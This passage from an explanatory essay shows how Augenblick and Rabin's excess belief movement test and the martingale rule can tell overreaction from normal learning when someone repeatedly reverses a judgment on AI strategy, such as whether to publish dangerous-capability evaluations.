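# Excess belief movement tests and what frequent reversals in AI strategy reveal about reasoning

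## Reversals in AI strategy and why rational beliefs should not move predictably

An excess belief movement test is a statistical check on how a person changes their mind. It compares how much the person's probabilities for a claim moved in total over successive dates with how much their uncertainty fell over the same period. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived the test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) from a property that the beliefs of any ideally rational reasoner must have. Applying the test doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true, which makes it attractive for questions that may stay unresolved for decades.

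AI strategy is such a subject. It concerns which actions by governments, companies, funders and researchers make the arrival of very capable AI systems safer, and which make it more dangerous. Because feedback is scarce, people settle many of these questions by argument, and a new argument can make a seemingly helpful action look harmful.

Suppose an analyst has to judge whether publishing tests of dangerous AI capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, lowers catastrophic risk on balance. She starts out mildly against publishing because she is generally cautious about dangerous information. Then a colleague points out that published results inform governments, which can hardly regulate a danger they know nothing about, and she decides that publishing helps. A week later she reads that the results feed a race, because each company learns how close its rivals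 are and hurries, and publishing now looks harmful to her. Next she hears that shared results help rivals agree on limits by giving them all the same evidence of danger, and she favours publishing again. Finally someone observes that the results show others what to build, and she turns against it. She has reversed her judgment four times and is back where she started, with no obvious reason to expect that a fifth argument would leave her view unchanged.

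### Crucial considerations and deliberation ladders

The vocabulary for this predicament comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The EA Forum's topic page *Crucial consideration* traces the central term to an article he published in 2007, and he explained it at length in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an Oxford conference (Bostrom, 2014). A crucial consideration is an argument, idea or fact that would overturn the conclusion a person would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts. Bostrom's example is a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, and who then notices that the compass needle has come loose. Even if the sums about water are right, the hiker may be walking in the wrong direction.

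For utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, he also defines a crucial consideration more narrowly, as one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A deliberation ladder is a sequence of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that point in opposing directions.

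His most developed ladder concerns funding for nanotechnology:

1. Fund it, because medicine, manufacturing and clean energy would gain.
2. Don't, because it could yield new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Do, because somebody will develop it anyway, and responsible people had better get there first.
4. Add no money, because the responsible people already lead and extra funding would only shorten the time to prepare.
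5. Push as hard as possible after all, because serious preparation starts only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish.
6. Oppose the funding, because superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance might otherwise come first and contain the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do nothing to contain theirs.
7. Don't oppose it, because opposition would alienate the very scientists whose help one needs on safeguards.

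Bostrom remarks that the same template could fit other technologies with upsides and downsides, and the analyst's four arguments about publishing clearly follow it. Bostrom's slides also include a second ladder, on whether to vote in a national election, with ten steps filled in and an eleventh left blank.

A ladder can also return a person to an earlier verdict for a different reason. The EA Forum's page describes someone who becomes vegan because of how factory farms treat animals, gives it up on the argument that eating animal products causes more animals to exist, and then becomes vegan again after concluding that those extra lives contain more suffering than good. This person returns to the original diet with different beliefs, so returning to an old verdict does not mean that nothing was learned.

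Bostrom finds it "disconcerting" that the practical conclusion keeps switching as the analysis goes deeper. He asks how much reason anyone has to hold their current conclusion if there may be further steps. He suggests several causes. Billions of people have tried to live ordinary good lives and have received plenty of feedback, while nobody has such experience with the far future. The utilitarian goal is itself hard to interpret, for instance in a universe that might be infinite. Humanity may be close enough to a pivotal period to see some of what matters, but not close enough to know what to do. And people may have found new conceptual tools only recently and still be making large discoveries with them. These conjectures are plausible, but he offers no data for them. The ladders are also illustrations, so they show how easily a clever person can construct reversals, not how often people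 go through them.

He admits he has no "crisp answer" on how to act, but he lists some partial remedies. He suggests avoiding hasty steps, especially irrevocable ones, and doing more analysis. He would give rival moral theories influence in proportion to their probability, as if they had delegates in a parliament. He also favors nearer and more manageable objectives while the grander reasoning remains unstable, and building up civilization's capacity to deliberate wisely. Finally, he advises people to assume that changes in expected value are probably smaller than they appear. Someone who meets a radical new argument will want to revise everything at once, but should revise less because such arguments keep turning up. This last advice is more about belief than action, and the rule of rational updating described below makes it more precise.

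Similar arguments are common in current discussions of AI. *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety* collects several from late 2025. Holden Karnofsky, a veteran AI strategist, says that even research on making AI systems behave as intended could do harm by drawing people away from a better approach or giving them a false sense of security. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, says that having only a few leading developers makes them easier to coordinate and regulate, but that their success would leave a very powerful technology in very few hands. Karnofsky also recalls that people have been excited at some points about giving government more power and at other points about giving it less. His recollection suggests reversals but doesn't establish them, because the people who wanted more government power may not have been the same people who wanted less.

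### Verdict, credence and size of effect

When the analyst changes her mind, three different things may be changing, and a bare report that she "flipped" does not distinguish them.

Her verdict is her judgment of whether publishing is helpful or harmful on balance. A reversal is a change from one verdict to the other.

Her credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that she gives to the claim that publishing lowers catastrophic risk on balance. In the simplest case, her verdict depends only on which side of 0.5 her credence is on. Her four reversals could then come from a credence that moved between 0.48 and 0.52 or from one that moved between 0.1 and 0.9, and the list of verdicts would be the same. In the first case, she was close to undecided the whole time and the arguments barely changed her credence. In the second, each reversal took her from being nearly sure of one conclusion to being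 nearly sure of its opposite.

The size of the effect is how much publishing would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that publishing would lower the risk by 1 in 1,000, and a credence of 0.4 that it would raise the risk by 2 in 1,000. The expected change is then 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2 in 1,000, a small increase in risk. If she goes by expected value, she should oppose publishing even though she thinks it would probably lower the risk. If she later learns that the possible increase is only half as large, her verdict reverses, although her credence about the direction of the effect has not changed.

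Karnofsky thinks his work could matter a great deal, but he is barely more confident than not that it does good. Luc Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, paraphrase him as seeing a 49% chance that his actions make things worse. In the interview passage they reproduce, he gives less favorable odds. He thinks the odds that his work does good are worse than 51 to 49 and closer to "50+ε%", or barely above even, and he expects them to move even closer to 50% as people learn of more considerations. In the same passage he calls AI safety work high impact. These views are consistent because the stakes can be enormous even when it is very unclear whether the work helps or harms. A person in that position should expect quite weak evidence to reverse their verdict.

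Bostrom proposes asking whether the world would be better with more or less of something before asking how much anyone can influence it. In 2014, he tentatively favoured slower progress in computer hardware and AI, and faster progress on the problem of controlling AI. He could not say whether more or less economic growth would be better.

A test of rational updating can use credence more directly than the other two. Credence has a fixed scale, so a change from 0.3 to 0.6 means the same thing for any claim, and probability theory puts firm limits on how it may change.

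### The martingale rule

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how credences should respond to evidence. A person considers how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then multiplies the odds on the claim by the ratio of the first probability to the second.

Suppose the analyst's credence that publishing lowers risk is 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2, and she is waiting for a study of how governments and companies reacted to earlier publications. She thinks a favourable finding is twice as probable if publishing lowers risk as if it doesn't, so it would raise her odds to 6 to 2, a credence of 0.75. On her assumptions, an unfavourable finding would lower her credence to 0.25. She gives the favourable finding a 70% chance, so the average credence she expects to have after the study is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.525 + 0.075 = 0.6, the same as her current credence.

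That is no accident of the numbers. Picture 1,000 equally likely situations, in 600 of which publishing lowers risk. The study sorts the 1,000 into 700 with a favourable finding, including 525 of the 600, and 300 with an unfavourable one, including the other 75. Sorting cannot change the total of 600, so the average over the two groups has to equal the starting credence. In general:

E[next credence | what is known now] = present credence

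Here E stands for the expected (average) value. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. In their 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin state the property for a whole history of beliefs, so that given every credence so far, the expected next credence equals the latest one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and rationality, named the same rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. LessWrong's reference page lists its textbook names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

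Yudkowsky illustrates a violation of this rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Judges took an evil life as proof of the accused woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, since witches were supposed to feign virtue. A judge who reasons this way knows before hearing any evidence that he will end up more convinced. The analyst would make the same mistake if she counted government action after a publication as proof that publishing works, and inaction as proof that the world needs more publishing.

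The rule allows someone to predict the direction of their next change of mind, as long as the expected change is zero. *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. They should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise, but it can rise by only one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by ninety-nine points, so the expected change is zero. Similarly, the analyst's probability is more likely to rise than fall after the study, but the 70% chance of gaining 0.15 is balanced by the 30% chance of losing 0.35.

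The reason is that a foreseen average change amounts to evidence she already has and is failing to use. If she is at 0.6 today and expects to be at 0.45 on average after next month's arguments, whatever supports that expectation is available to her now, and she should be at 0.45 already. *Your future self's credences should be unpredictable to you* compares this to a stock market, where traders who foresee tomorrow's price buy or sell today until the difference is gone. Leaving the gap open would also cost her money. At 0.6 she would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, while expecting to sell it next month for 45 cents on average. (The rule assumes that only evidence will move her; a person who expects brainwashing or forgetfulness has no reason to adopt the resulting beliefs early.)

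It can be rational to hold a belief while knowing that it will change. The analyst's 0.6 is rational even though she knows she will move to either 0.75 or 0.25, and gives a 30% chance to a reversal. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, argues that a well-calibrated person who thinks about AI often should expect their probability of catastrophe to shift by a percentage point in many weeks.

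How much reversal a person may expect depends on how confident they are now. Carlsmith points out that a person should assign at most a 1 in x chance to any of their credences ever growing x-fold. If the analyst's credence that publishing lowers risk is 0.6, her credence that it does not is 0.4. The latter needs to grow only 1.25-fold to reach even odds, so she can consistently assign up to an 80% chance to her credence in favour falling to 0.5 or lower at some later time. If she starts at 0.9 in favour, the limit is 20%. Someone who declares 90% confidence in an AI intervention, but also admits that the next good argument will probably turn them against it, is therefore inconsistent, and either their confidence or their expectation of reversal is too high.

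### Three readings of repeated reversals

A rational person can therefore reverse their judgment, and can even expect to. Repeated reversals still need explaining. When someone judges an intervention helpful, then harmful, then helpful again, does the pattern reveal a fault in their reasoning, and if so, which one? There are three ways to interpret it.

- **Overreaction.** Each argument moves the person further than it warrants, and the credences show more movement than the uncertainty they resolve can account for, a mismatch that Augenblick and Rabin trace to biases such as giving new signals too much weight or old information too little.
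- **Normal learning.** The question is close and evidence arrives often, so a well-calibrated credence crosses the midpoint repeatedly, much as Kwa's argument about frequent small changes would lead one to expect.
- **Too little movement underneath.** The verdict flips on the surface while the credences that matter most lag behind evidence the person could already foresee, which is the failure Carlsmith suspects in people, himself included, who grow more worried about AI each time a predictable advance arrives.

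## How the excess movement test works and how many reversals it allows

Telling overreaction from normal learning requires a measure of how much a person's credence has moved and a standard for how much it should have moved. Augenblick and Rabin provide both, using only a dated record of the person's credences. Their method works without information about which arguments the person heard or how strong those arguments were.

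### Movement and uncertainty reduction

A belief stream is one person's dated credences in one claim, in order. Its movement is the sum of the squared changes:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + (p₃ − p₂)² + …

A change from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.04, and a change back to 0.5 adds another 0.04. Because each change is squared, a sudden change counts for more than a gradual one of the same total size. A jump from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.16, while four steps of 0.1 to the same value add only 0.04 in total.

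Uncertainty at any date is p(1 − p), where p is the credence at that date. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9 and to zero at certainty. Uncertainty reduction is uncertainty at the start of the stream minus uncertainty at the end, so it is negative for someone who finishes less sure than they began. Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction.

The theorem is that a rational reasoner's expected movement equals their expected uncertainty reduction, over any stretch of time and for any kind of evidence. The analyst who was waiting for a study of earlier publications is an example. Her credence was 0.6, with a 70% chance of rising to 0.75 and a 30% chance of falling to 0.25. The rise would add 0.0225 of movement and the fall would add 0.1225, so her expected movement is 0.7 × 0.0225 + 0.3 × 0.1225 = 0.0525. Her uncertainty is 0.24 before the study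 and 0.1875 after it, whatever the result, which is also a reduction of 0.0525. The two quantities match only on average. If the study is favourable, her movement is 0.03 less than her uncertainty reduction, and if it is unfavourable, her movement is 0.07 more.

The proof takes a few lines. Write p for the present credence and q for the next one. The excess movement of a single step is then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

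Expanding the left side cancels the two q² terms and leaves 2p² − 2pq − p + q, which is the right side multiplied out. At the present date p is known, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. The martingale rule makes the average of q equal to p, so p − q averages zero, and so does its product with 2p − 1. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole stream.

This proof requires only the martingale rule. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, restate the published theorem and note that the rule is a weaker requirement than full rationality, since a person could ignore some evidence and still satisfy it. Augenblick and Rabin found the equality in a footnote of a 1977 mathematics paper, but they knew of nobody who had used it to check whether people update rationally.

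In their smallest example, a person watches two fair coins land one after the other and tracks her credence that both will be heads, which starts at 1/4.

| Coins | Credences | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

All four outcomes are equally likely, so her expected movement is (5 + 5 + 1 + 1)/64 = 3/16. Her uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4, which is also 3/16, and always falls to zero. If other evidence had settled the same question in many small steps or in one large one, the possible amounts of movement would have been different, but their average would still have been 3/16.

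Squaring is essential because a rational person could accumulate any amount of movement if it were the plain sum of the distances travelled. A credence that takes a hundred steps of 0.01 travels a total distance of 1, and with smaller and more numerous steps the distance grows without limit, while the sum of squares stays limited. Other pairs of measures would also work, such as Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, with a matching measure of movement. Augenblick and Rabin mention this pair but chose squares for their simplicity.

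### A budget for movement

When a question gets a definite answer, the final uncertainty is zero, so expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start. For someone who begins at 50%, that is 0.25. Many questions in AI strategy may never get a definite answer, but 0.25 is still the maximum, because the remaining uncertainty can't be negative and expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This maximum applies to the total movement over all of a person's updates on the question, however many arguments they hear. For someone who starts at 90%, the maximum is 0.09, because there is less uncertainty to remove.

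A move from 50% to 60% uses 0.01 of the 0.25 budget, and each later swing between 60% and 40% uses 0.04. Six of these swings use up the rest. A single swing between 20% and 80% uses 0.36, more than the whole budget.

The movement budget is an average, so a rational person can exceed it by chance. The coin watcher does so half the time, whenever the first coin lands heads. To call a single stream suspicious, an investigator needs to know how much movement would be rare for a rational person. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft gives several cutoffs for a stream that starts at 50%. A rational reasoner has at most a 5% chance of exceeding any given cutoff.

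The crudest cutoff is 5. It follows from Markov's inequality, which says that a quantity that is never negative can rarely be many times its average. If movement had more than a 5% chance of exceeding 5, that possibility alone would push the average above 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, which is its limit. Augenblick and Rabin lower the cutoff to 2.69 by showing that the variance of movement is also limited. A longer proof lowers it to 2.07, using the fact that the expected future movement is at most 0.25 however much a person's credence has already moved. After searching numerically through the possible processes, they believe the true cutoff is about 1.31, but they have not proved this.

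All four cutoffs allow for the most erratic evidence that is logically possible. Under ordinary conditions, a much smaller amount of movement would already be surprising. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a person who receives a long stream of independent signals, each with a 75% chance of being right. The correct 5% cutoff in that setting was about 0.65, and only 0.2% of the streams reached 1.31. Nobody knows what process generates arguments about AI strategy, so anyone testing how people respond to them has to use the worst-case cutoffs and will miss some overreaction.

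The cutoffs also hold for questions that stay open. If the answer were revealed the day after the record ends, that would add one more change to the stream and could only increase its movement. A cutoff that is safe for the longer stream is therefore also safe for the shorter one.

### How many reversals are too many

Someone who starts at 50% passes the 1.31 cutoff after 4 swings between 20% and 80%, 33 between 40% and 60%, or 131 between 45% and 55%. Passing the proved cutoff of 2.07 takes 6, 52 and 207 swings, respectively.

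These numbers are generous because the cutoffs have to cover every kind of rational stream, including those with a few very large changes. A single move from 5% to certainty adds 0.9 of movement, and a rational person will occasionally make one. A cutoff high enough to allow such moves also allows dozens of small swings. Moving repeatedly between the same two levels is a more specific pattern, so a bound designed for it can be much stricter.

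Such a bound follows from Doob's maximal inequality, a standard result about martingales named after the mathematician Joseph Doob. Fix a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b, say 0.4 and 0.6. A crossing is a passage from the lower threshold or below to the upper threshold or above, or back again, by any route. Suppose the analyst's credence is now 0.4, and let x be the chance that it ever reaches 0.6. Imagine that she freezes it the moment it gets there. Freezing a martingale leaves its average unchanged, so the average of her eventual credence is still 0.4. But the cases in which she reaches 0.6 contribute at least 0.6x to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So 0.6x is at most 0.4, and x is at most 2/3. In general:

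chance of an upward crossing ≤ a / b

chance of a downward crossing ≤ (1 − b) / (1 − a)

The second line applies the same argument to her credence that the claim is false. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 it also gives 2/3.

Each limit holds regardless of what happened before, so we can multiply them. Once her credence has first reached either threshold, the probability of at least k further crossings is at most (2/3)ᵏ. This limit is 5.9% for seven crossings and 3.9% for eight, so eight are enough to reject rational updating at the 5% level. With thresholds of 20% and 80%, each crossing has a probability of at most 1/4, and three are enough. With thresholds of 45% and 55%, the probability is at most 9/11, and rejection takes fifteen crossings.

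| Thresholds | Movement per swing | Swings to pass 2.07 (proved) | Swings to pass 1.31 (numerical) | Crossings needed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.36 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.04 | 52 | 33 | 8 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.01 | 207 | 131 | 15 |

The same reasoning limits the average number of crossings. After first reaching 40% or 60%, a rational person can expect at most 2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2 crossings between them. The limit is 1/3 of a crossing for thresholds of 20% and 80%, and 4.5 crossings for 45% and 55%.

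A rational person who starts at 50% can average at most two crossings between 40% and 60%, although the movement budget is large enough for six, because most of the budget goes on settling the question. Suppose that at 40%, the person's next piece of evidence will either take them to 60% or prove the claim false, and that at 60%, it will either take them back to 40% or prove the claim true. This process produces the most reversals, on average, that rationality allows for these thresholds. The first move from 50% uses 0.01, the average two crossings use 2 × 0.04, and the final jump to certainty uses 0.16, which adds up to 0.25. Nobody can plan to use the whole budget on reversals, because whenever another swing is possible, the evidence might settle the question instead.

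The analyst reversed her position on publishing tests of dangerous capabilities four times. If her credence ran between 0.1 and 0.9, those reversals are almost impossible to reconcile with rational updating, because each crossing had a chance of at most 1/9 and four in a row had a chance of at most 1 in 6,561. Her movement was 4 × 0.64 = 2.56, which also exceeds the Markov cutoff of 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 for someone who starts at 0.1. If her credence ran between 0.48 and 0.52, the reversals are unremarkable, because four crossings could have a probability as high as 73% and her movement was only 0.0064.

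The test therefore sets no limit on reversals as such. As the two thresholds approach 50%, the chance of each crossing approaches 1, and when they meet, the bound rules out nothing. With thresholds of 49% and 51%, it takes 75 crossings to reject. A record of verdicts without credences cannot fail the test, however often the verdicts change.

An investigator must fix the thresholds before looking at the record. Someone who has seen the credences can easily pick a pair of thresholds just inside the person's swings, and trying many pairs gives a rational person many chances to fail. One remedy for an investigator who wants to try five pairs is to require 1% significance from each, which raises the number of crossings needed between 40% and 60% from eight to twelve. Selecting the person to test creates the same problem. Among a thousand rational strategists, as many as fifty could exceed a 5%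 cutoff, and those fifty are the ones whose changes of mind other people would notice. An investigator may, however, check the record every week and stop as soon as the count is high enough, because the crossing bound covers the whole future at once.

### Pooling many belief streams

Most records are too short and too calm for single-stream tests. Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend pooling as their main method. The investigator collects every one-step change from many people and many claims, computes the excess movement of each step, and asks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would allow:

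Z = √n × (average excess movement) / (standard deviation of excess movement)

Here n is the number of steps. For a large enough collection of rational streams, Z follows the standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The streams can start at different credences and cover different subjects, because the expected excess of every step is zero.

The number of steps is a poor guide to whether a collection is large enough. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe, and who has a tiny chance of committing one on any given day. An observer initially gives him a 50% chance of winning. Each day without a gaffe raises her credence slightly and contributes a small negative excess. Thousands of such days would look like overwhelming evidence of too little movement, even though she is perfectly rational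 and the outcome she saw had a 50% chance. The data lack the large positive excess that a gaffe would have produced.

Their remedy is a rule of thumb that total movement in the pooled data should be at least 3. They chose it after simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of rational belief changes. With total movement of 3, the nominal 5% test wrongly rejected less than 7.5% of the time in 93% of the mixtures. Reaching 3 takes about 12 resolved questions that start at 50%, or 34 that start at 10%. If one person's record on one question reached 3, it would already be evidence of excess movement, because it would have passed the proved cutoffs.

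The rule does not prevent all false alarms. In another simulation, Augenblick and Rabin gave rational people signals that were right 95% of the time. With thirty streams that started at 50%, the expected movement was 7.5, well above 3, but the test still wrongly rejected rationality 15% of the time. With a hundred streams, the rate fell to the proper 5%. So a barely significant result from a small collection with a few dramatic changes deserves some doubt.

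The formula also assumes that the streams are independent. People who work on AI strategy read the same essays and hear the same news, so if fifty of them change their minds in the same week, that provides much less information than fifty independent changes would. When Augenblick and Rabin analysed forecasters who were answering the same questions, they adjusted the standard errors for this overlap.

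They measure the size of a departure by dividing average movement by average uncertainty reduction. In a large collection of rational streams, the expected value of this normalised ratio is close to 1. They found a ratio of 1.2 for a large panel of geopolitical forecasters, which means the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the uncertainty reduction can account for. The investigator should average before dividing, because some steps reduce uncertainty by almost nothing and others increase it, which would make an average of the separate ratios erratic.

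### Errors that the test cannot see

The factor 2p − 1 in the proof determines which errors count. If the analyst is at 0.75 and will on average be at 0.70 next month, her expected excess is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If she is at 0.25 and will on average be at 0.30, the excess is the same. Positive excess movement therefore means that her beliefs tend to move back towards 50%, and negative excess means that they tend to move away from it.

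At exactly 50% the factor is zero. A person who moves from 50% to 75% every time they meet a new question breaks the martingale rule, since they could foresee the rise. But each move reduces uncertainty by as much as it adds movement, so the excess is zero. Near 50% the factor is small, and at 0.48 it is only −0.04. This is a problem for studying reversals, because people who are nearly undecided change their verdicts most easily. An analyst who wavers between 0.48 and 0.52 might be overreacting badly to very weak arguments, and the test would not detect it from a realistic record of her credences.

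Too little movement is harder to detect than too much. If the observer of the careful politician goes from 50% to certainty in a hundred equal steps, her total movement is 0.0025 instead of 0.25, but a rational person in her position had a 50% chance of producing a record with so little movement. Low movement in a single stream is therefore never enough to reject rational updating. Low movement across several streams can be, but the worst-case bounds are weak. For 200 independent streams that start at 50%, total movement should average 50 and fall between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95% probability. For 20 streams, the upper limit is 16.2 and there is no lower limit. By the same formula, a lower limit above zero appears only with more than a hundred streams. The pooled test needs fewer assumptions about the worst case and does better, but no version of the test can confirm a suspicion that one particular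 strategist moves too little.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people revise their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. A record that mixes the two could have a ratio near 1 despite both errors. An investigator should examine weak and strong evidence separately, or early and late periods, if the record can be divided that way.

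A person can pass the test and still be wrong. Someone who misunderstands the world completely, but updates consistently within that misunderstanding, will show no excess movement until the answer is known and the investigator can add it to the end of the stream. Someone who never reads counterarguments will also pass, because their credence behaves like that of a person who received less evidence. Augenblick and Rabin regard this tolerance as partly a virtue, because a rational person may reasonably miss some of the news. It also means an investigator who sees only every third credence can still run the test, because the shorter record is what a rational person would produce if the evidence arrived in larger batches.

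### Reporting noise

People rarely report a credence exactly. Someone might answer 55% one morning and 48% the next, having learned nothing in between. Suppose each report equals the true credence plus an independent random error with mean zero and variance s². The error at the start of a step adds s² to the expected squared change, and the error at the end adds another s². Because both errors have the same variance, they leave expected uncertainty reduction unchanged. Noise therefore adds 2s² to expected excess movement per step, which always pushes the result toward apparent overreaction.

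For a typical error of 5 percentage points, s² is 0.0025 and noise adds 0.005 to each step. After fifty reports, it has added 0.25, which is the entire budget of a person who starts at 50%, even if that person's true credence never changed. More frequent reporting makes this worse because each extra report adds noise without adding evidence.

Augenblick and Rabin are not very worried about this problem. They simulated a person who receives twenty signals and whose reports near 50% fall within a band 20 points wide 95% of the time, about the same noise as in the example above. The normalised ratio rose only to 1.084. But the simulated person soon became nearly certain, and errors have to shrink as a credence approaches 0 or 1. A strategist who hovers near 50% for years makes the full error in every report and has little real movement by comparison. In the same simulation, rounding to the nearest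 5% made almost no difference, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised the ratio to 1.094. In other settings, the effect of rounding was small but unpredictable, and sometimes changed direction.

They also ask whether the investigator should always subtract such noise. If the analyst's real opinion changes from day to day for no reason, her beliefs do move too much, and subtracting those changes would remove the excess movement the test is meant to find. If her opinion is steady and she merely has trouble putting it into a number, the investigator should subtract the noise. The credences alone cannot distinguish these cases.

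To make the correction, an investigator needs to estimate s², for instance by asking the same question twice within an hour. Augenblick and Lazarus estimate the noise in option prices from trading within the day and remove it before they look for excess movement. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) also correct for noise when they apply the test to language models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, because otherwise a perfectly rational system with noisily measured beliefs would appear to overreact.

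Noise can create false crossings too, though a wide gap between the thresholds makes them less likely. With errors of 5 points, a person whose belief stays at 50% will report 60% or more only about once in forty answers. The same person will report 55% or more about once in six answers, and could soon accumulate fifteen crossings between 45% and 55% without changing their mind.

### Estimates of size or date

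Many statements about AI are estimates of a quantity, such as the year some capability will arrive or how much a policy would lower the risk of catastrophe. A rational person's expected value for a quantity is also a martingale, but the same cutoffs don't apply because a quantity has no natural scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of estimates, there is some process under which a rational person would be almost certain to produce that sequence.

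Their example is an estimate that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. This is practically impossible if the quantity can only be 0 or 1, which makes the estimate a credence, but it can be routine if the quantity could be ten billion or minus ten billion. In that case, on each upward bounce, a tiny chance that the estimate will instead fall to minus ten billion balances the likely rise of 0.98.

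The test works again once we know the person's variance, which is the average squared distance they expect between the quantity and its expected value. A second result is that the expected movement in the estimates equals the expected fall in this variance. For a claim that is either true or false, the variance is p(1 − p), so the credence p is enough to compute it. For a date or an effect size, the person has to report the variance separately, or at least state limits on the quantity.

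Suppose someone's expected date for a capability is 2040, and they are certain that it will arrive between 2030 and 2060. The largest possible variance is then (2060 − 2040) × (2040 − 2030) = 200 squared years. A ten-year change in the expected date adds 100 squared years of movement, so the test allows at most two such changes on average. Without the 2030 and 2060 limits, the expected movement would have no upper limit. The test applies to the mean date. Many forecasters instead give a median, the date they consider as likely to be too early as too late, and a rational person's median can drift in a predictable direction.

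The same difficulty arises when a verdict reverses because the estimated size of an effect has changed, since the recorded credences don't move. To examine such a reversal, an investigator would need the person's expected effect and variance at each date, which people rarely write down.

Economists have run tests of this kind where they could measure people's uncertainty. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, used a nationally representative survey of what people expected to earn and found that average movement was 518% of average uncertainty reduction. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain so large a ratio.

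Stock prices are estimates of value, and the idea of testing them for excess movement goes back to the economist Robert Shiller. In 1981 he reported that they varied more than changes in dividends could explain. Augenblick and Lazarus note that his conclusion is still contested because it assumes that investors discount future income at a constant rate.

### Comparison with autocorrelation tests

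The more common way to check whether a series is a martingale is to look for autocorrelation, a relation between each change and the one before it. If rises and falls tend to alternate, the next change is partly predictable. This test seems well suited to someone who keeps switching between judging something helpful and judging it harmful, but it has two drawbacks.

An autocorrelation test ignores the size of belief changes, so it treats a credence that alternates between 0.499 and 0.501 the same as one that alternates between 0.01 and 0.99, even though only the first pattern can be common for a rational person. Augenblick and Rabin show that any test that ignores size in this way will sometimes reject streams that a rational person was very likely to produce.

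A test for correlation between successive changes also depends on the choice of interval. Someone who overreacts to an essay and recovers after three weeks may show no correlation between one week's change and the next. The excess movement test compares each credence with a fixed value, 50%, so it doesn't matter how long the recovery takes.

Augenblick and Rabin compared the statistical power of the two methods by simulating people with known biases who started at 50% and received signals that were right three times out of four. When these people overreacted, treating each signal as somewhat stronger than it was (raising its likelihood ratio to the power 1.2), the excess movement test detected the bias in 62% of samples of a hundred streams, against 14% for the simplest autocorrelation test. When they treated each signal as somewhat weaker than it was, the figures were 63% and 14%. With only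 ten streams, both tests rarely detected overreaction, doing so in 10% and 7% of samples.

Augenblick and Rabin compared the tests on biases that theirs was designed to catch, so the comparison favours it. They acknowledge that autocorrelation would probably do better against a person who overreacts to each argument and corrects the mistake in the next period. An even simpler test, which checks whether credences drift in one direction on average, did much better when people updated correctly but started at 60% although the true chance was 50%. With a hundred streams, it caught the wrong starting point 52% of the time, while the excess movement test caught it 6% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate.

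## The view that frequent reversals show overreaction to arguments

After changing her mind four times about publishing capability tests, the analyst has evidence she lacked at the start about how her view responds to new arguments. The case that her reversals show overreaction begins with that evidence.

### What a record of reversals implies about confidence

Suppose her credence has swung between 10% and 90%, and she is now 90% sure that publishing does harm. All four arguments so far reversed her verdict. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to extrapolate from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the tally. It gives a 5/6 chance that a fifth argument will reverse her verdict and leave her 10% sure of harm. Even if she would become certain of harm otherwise, her expected credence after the fifth argument is at most 5/6 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.25.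 The martingale rule requires her credence today to equal that expected value, so she cannot consistently hold 0.9.

Dropping to 0.25 doesn't solve her problem. The same method gives a 5/7 chance that the fifth and sixth arguments will both reverse her and bring her back to 90%, so her average credence after the sixth would be at least 5/7 × 0.9 = 0.64. No credence she could hold today equals both averages. If she expects arguments to keep alternating sides, she can avoid this conflict by allowing for that now, staying close to the middle and letting each new argument move her only a little.

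On this view, her mistake was being too confident at each stage. She could reply that a fifth argument may never come or may not move her, and four reversals are indeed a small sample. But to stay at 90%, she has to put the chance of another such reversal at 1 in 9 or less, even though all four arguments so far have reversed her view.

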